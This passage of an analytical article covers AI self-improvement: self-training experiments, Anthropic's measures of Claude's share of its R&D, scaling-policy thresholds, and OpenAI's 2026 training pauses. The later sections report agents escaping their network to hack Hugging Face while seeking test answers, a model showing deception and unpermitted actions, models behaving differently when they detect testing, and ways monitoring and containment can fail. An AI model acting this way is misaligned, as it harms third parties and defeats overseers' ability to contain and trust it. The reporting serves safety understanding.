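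This is strong evidence that retraining can begin without an instruction to retrain. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots have less reason to worry, because chatting with a model does not give it access to its own weights or a way to release new ones. The risk is greater for an organisation that runs an open model on its own computers and gives an agent broad permissions, although a single unrequested update there is still not a runaway loop.

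### Agents that rewrite only their own code

Some systems that researchers call self-improving never change a model's weights. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, tools and a record of its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that The Rio Times mentions as a forerunner of Fan's work, rewrites that software. Fan and colleagues also distinguish between changing the weights and changing the surrounding software when they compare methods of self-improvement.

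Better code can make an agent considerably more useful, for example by having it test its work before submitting it. But the model stays the same, and anyone who runs it without the new code doesn't get the benefit. A bad change is also easier to reverse, because a programmer can read the code and delete it.

Rewriting code could still contribute to runaway improvement, since an agent with better tools might write even better tools. But it does not retrain the model, so it cannot cause model collapse.

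### Did any of the gains compound?

Gains compound only when one improvement makes the next one larger or easier to achieve. The table compares the experiments on that basis.

| Experiment | What judged the changes | Did updates build on each other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | Yes, for two rounds | Improved, by slightly less in the second round |
| Zweiger and colleagues (SEAL) | Questions supplied with each passage | Yes | Improved for two rounds, then slowed |
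| Kongsilp's shop, true outcomes | The shop's own score | Yes, for up to a year | Improved for about a week, then levelled off |
| Kongsilp's shop, self-judging | The model itself | Yes, for up to a year | Improved for about a week, then decayed |
| Fan and colleagues | Tests on practice problems, then the model itself | No | Best single gain was 6.6 points |
| Takehi and colleagues | Tests of the smaller model | No repeated loop | Large gain from repairing one fault |

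None of these experiments shows compounding gains. Yuan and colleagues came closest, because their model became better at both answering and grading, and the improved grader chose the data for the next round. But the second round added slightly less than the first. The drop was small enough that many more rounds might have helped, so the result doesn't establish where the improvement would have stopped.

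Decay has better support than runaway improvement, since Kongsilp observed it over many rounds and in most of the runs without an accurate judge. In the worst cases, the decay continued until the model could do almost nothing. But self-training does not always lead to decay, since Yuan's model did not collapse while judging itself, and SEAL kept improving with questions from outside. These experiments differed in loop length, model size and judge quality, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

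Fan's method offers a fairly simple way to look for compounding. Researchers could let the model from session 8 edit itself, give the edited model another session, and continue for ten rounds, with new test problems each time. They would need to measure both how well each version edits weights and how well it does mathematics. A model that finishes more of its answers might be a slightly better editor, but once it finishes nearly all of them, any further improvement would have to come from something else.

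## How much of building the next model is done by models

Most of the self-training experiments used small models, and their gains soon levelled off. The leading AI companies run a slower and much larger loop, in which each generation of models helps build the next. A company's existing models, including some it has never released, write code for their successor, make some of its training data, grade its answers and run experiments on how to train it. Runaway improvement, if it happens at all, is most likely to happen in this loop.

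### A loop between generations

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages. At first, people wrote the code. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and later they used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. At the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models on their own. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that stage and that reaching it is not inevitable.

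A model that helps build its successor isn't changing itself. If Claude finds a way to make Anthropic's training software faster, its own weights stay the same and it becomes no more capable. Any benefit goes to a later model, which Anthropic still has to train, test and deploy. Even Olmo 3, a fairly small model, took about 56 days to train. The work also happens on the company's own computers, with permissions the company has granted. Somebody asking Claude for a recipe plays no part in it, unless that chat later ends up in the training data.

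Both kinds of runaway could occur in this loop. A more capable model might speed up research on its successor, and a model with a hidden fault might pass it on. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models could reproduce their flaws in future models, and that this could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### What Anthropic has counted

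Anthropic has published several figures on how much of this work Claude does, and they measure quite different things.

The best-known measure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this a conservative count, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not from people. In an October filing it put the share at over 90% of code contributions for September. These figures measure how much of the code Claude wrote, not how useful it was, and a share already above 90% can't rise much further even if AI contributes more.

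The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

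By August, the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The number falls from eight to four to less than two as the measure gets closer to the speed of research. The figures come from different months and methods, but a drop like this is expected if writing code was only one of several things slowing the work.

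In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to a loop than the share of code, because leading a piece of work involves deciding what to do next. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not reliably assess how much another model contributed.

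A share can also rise without any human work disappearing. Suppose people lead 100 projects in both months, and in August Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%, although the original 100 projects have not sped up. Something like this happens at Anthropic. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

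### Can Claude do research?

Anthropic has also tested Claude on research tasks, with results that depend heavily on how much of the problem people define in advance.

Claude does best when both the goal and the scoring method are fixed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

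In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

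The third test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

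Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had done badly, so that result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been a good one, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it has caught up with people's.

Anthropic argues that it may not matter much if Claude never develops good judgement about which problems to study. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. On this view, even a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration".

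The argument is persuasive about faster research but less so about compounding. If Claude takes over the routine work, research will speed up, perhaps by a lot. But Anthropic's figures mostly measure how much work gets done, so they don't establish that each gain brings the next one sooner.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project now takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still go only about 1.7 times as fast.

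Anthropic's staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and have more ideas than they can pursue. Automated review helps, but when the company tested its review tool on past code changes, it found that the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. However quickly an agent thinks of experiments, they also have to wait for chips.

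METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to infer from the eightfold rise in code how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done. METR's calculation treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else. In the simplest version of such a model, eight times as much code multiplies total output by

8^*a*,

where *a* is the share of the output that depends on code. With a made-up share of one third, output doubles. With a share of one half, it rises 2.8 times.

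METR then varied how well extra code substitutes for other work, and the result hardly changed. If AI had made coding far faster and extra code were also very valuable, engineers would have written more than eight times as much, so the eightfold figure rules out the most extreme estimates. But the calculation is about researchers' output and does not show how quickly the models themselves are improving.

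Google DeepMind tried to measure progress directly, and in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The 88% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because the first is a share of code changes and the second is a share of pieces of research work.

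In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements may be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep improving at the same rate, and AI could be providing much of that extra effort without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "self-improvement" loosely, to mean any help from AI. The October report is the better evidence because it contains measurements, though Google made them itself.

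### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for what would count as a dramatic speed-up in AI research. Under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's models can cross this threshold in two ways.

- **Replacement.** The models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).
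- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It must be plausible that the automation of research explains much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times more efficient, the combined gain is 9 times a year. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the threshold would require a gain of about 81 times in a single year, not 18.

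In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it means doubled progress in capabilities, not doubled researcher productivity. This makes the threshold much harder to reach, since researchers who are twice as productive may still share the same number of chips. The threshold also requires further acceleration, which brings it close to the definition of runaway improvement. By itself, a doubling could be a one-off gain, after which progress continues at a new steady rate.

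After its first public filing for a share offering in October, Anthropic added a warning about this threshold. In the amended filing, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company says it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The July policy's wording is slightly different ("dramatic acceleration"), but the warning evidently concerns acceleration, not the replacement of Anthropic's whole research staff.

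It is hard to judge how seriously to take this. Companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and by writing "may", Anthropic doesn't commit itself to any particular probability. But the statement is unusually specific for a filing. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could declare the threshold met before anyone outside sees faster improvement.

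Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold will also take a good deal of judgement. In February, when the policy had a different AI-research threshold, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans in that case include keeping logs of all critical AI development work, using AI to search them for problems, and publishing a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic also recommends much stricter precautions for the whole industry, but it does not promise to follow them on its own. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has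 a significant lead.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work three times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August | Its agents had hacked another company, and its coming Astra model showed signs of critical hacking ability | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
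| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | Held the model back |

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a swarm of agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their network while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new precautions to this incident and the early evidence about Astra.

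The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to release. When it ended, the largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models did with tools during training. Software examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running a model.

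OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testers reported deception and actions taken without permission. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), dated 30 September, mentions that OpenAI had decided that week to hold back a new model, presumably this one, after it did poorly in safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

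That November document also describes new safety reviews. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it enters the next stage. The review before staff use matters most for this loop, because staff can then start using the model to help build its successor.

During the research stage, OpenAI trains its most capable models without a live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For other problems, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

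The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, which can take much longer. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A serious problem could therefore continue for about an hour after it is detected. That is very short compared with the weeks it takes to train a model, but a long time when an agent is breaking into another company's computers.

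The three triggers for OpenAI's pause were hacking, a failure of containment and bad behaviour in tests. None of them concerned the speed of AI research, and nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI would have paused if its models had begun to improve at twice the usual rate while behaving well. Anthropic's threshold does concern speed, but crossing it does not require a pause.

### Are these brakes enough?

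There is a reasonable case that people can still stop the loop, at least for now. OpenAI has paused training twice and held back a flagship model, all within about two months and at considerable cost. There are also many chances to intervene, because each generation needs chips, weeks of training, and people willing to approve the next stage. A loop that takes weeks or months to go round is much easier to stop than one that takes hours. People still choose most of the research directions, and Google DeepMind's measurements suggest that AI's help has not yet made progress much faster.

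OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The first argument against is that both training pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and in the first case the damage was to another company. The tests did catch GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but they may become less reliable as models improve. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in a draft of its share-offering document, that its ability to assess a model's safety is significantly limited when the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on reading a model's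 written reasoning, which Fortune notes does not always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

The safety checks also rely increasingly on models. According to Help Net Security, models at OpenAI already investigate alerts and test containment, and the company expects them to do most of its security work soon. This may be unavoidable, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. But if a model and its monitor come from the same family, they may share a blind spot, and a fault both inherited would be especially hard to notice. In its policy, Anthropic recognises a worse possibility, that models used inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

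Competition is probably the biggest weakness. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, even though Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the October filing as making "closing the loop" the core of Anthropic's business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI's contribution to its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company is therefore trying to create the conditions in which its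 own checks would be least likely to keep up.

Current safeguards look fairly good at stopping a model that visibly misbehaves. They look much weaker against a fault that the tests miss, or against well-behaved models that improve faster than people can evaluate them. Better tests would help catch hidden faults, but giving evaluators time to keep up would require a company to give up a lead, or several companies to slow down together.

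Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *When AI builds itself*, it acknowledges that this would be difficult to arrange. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.
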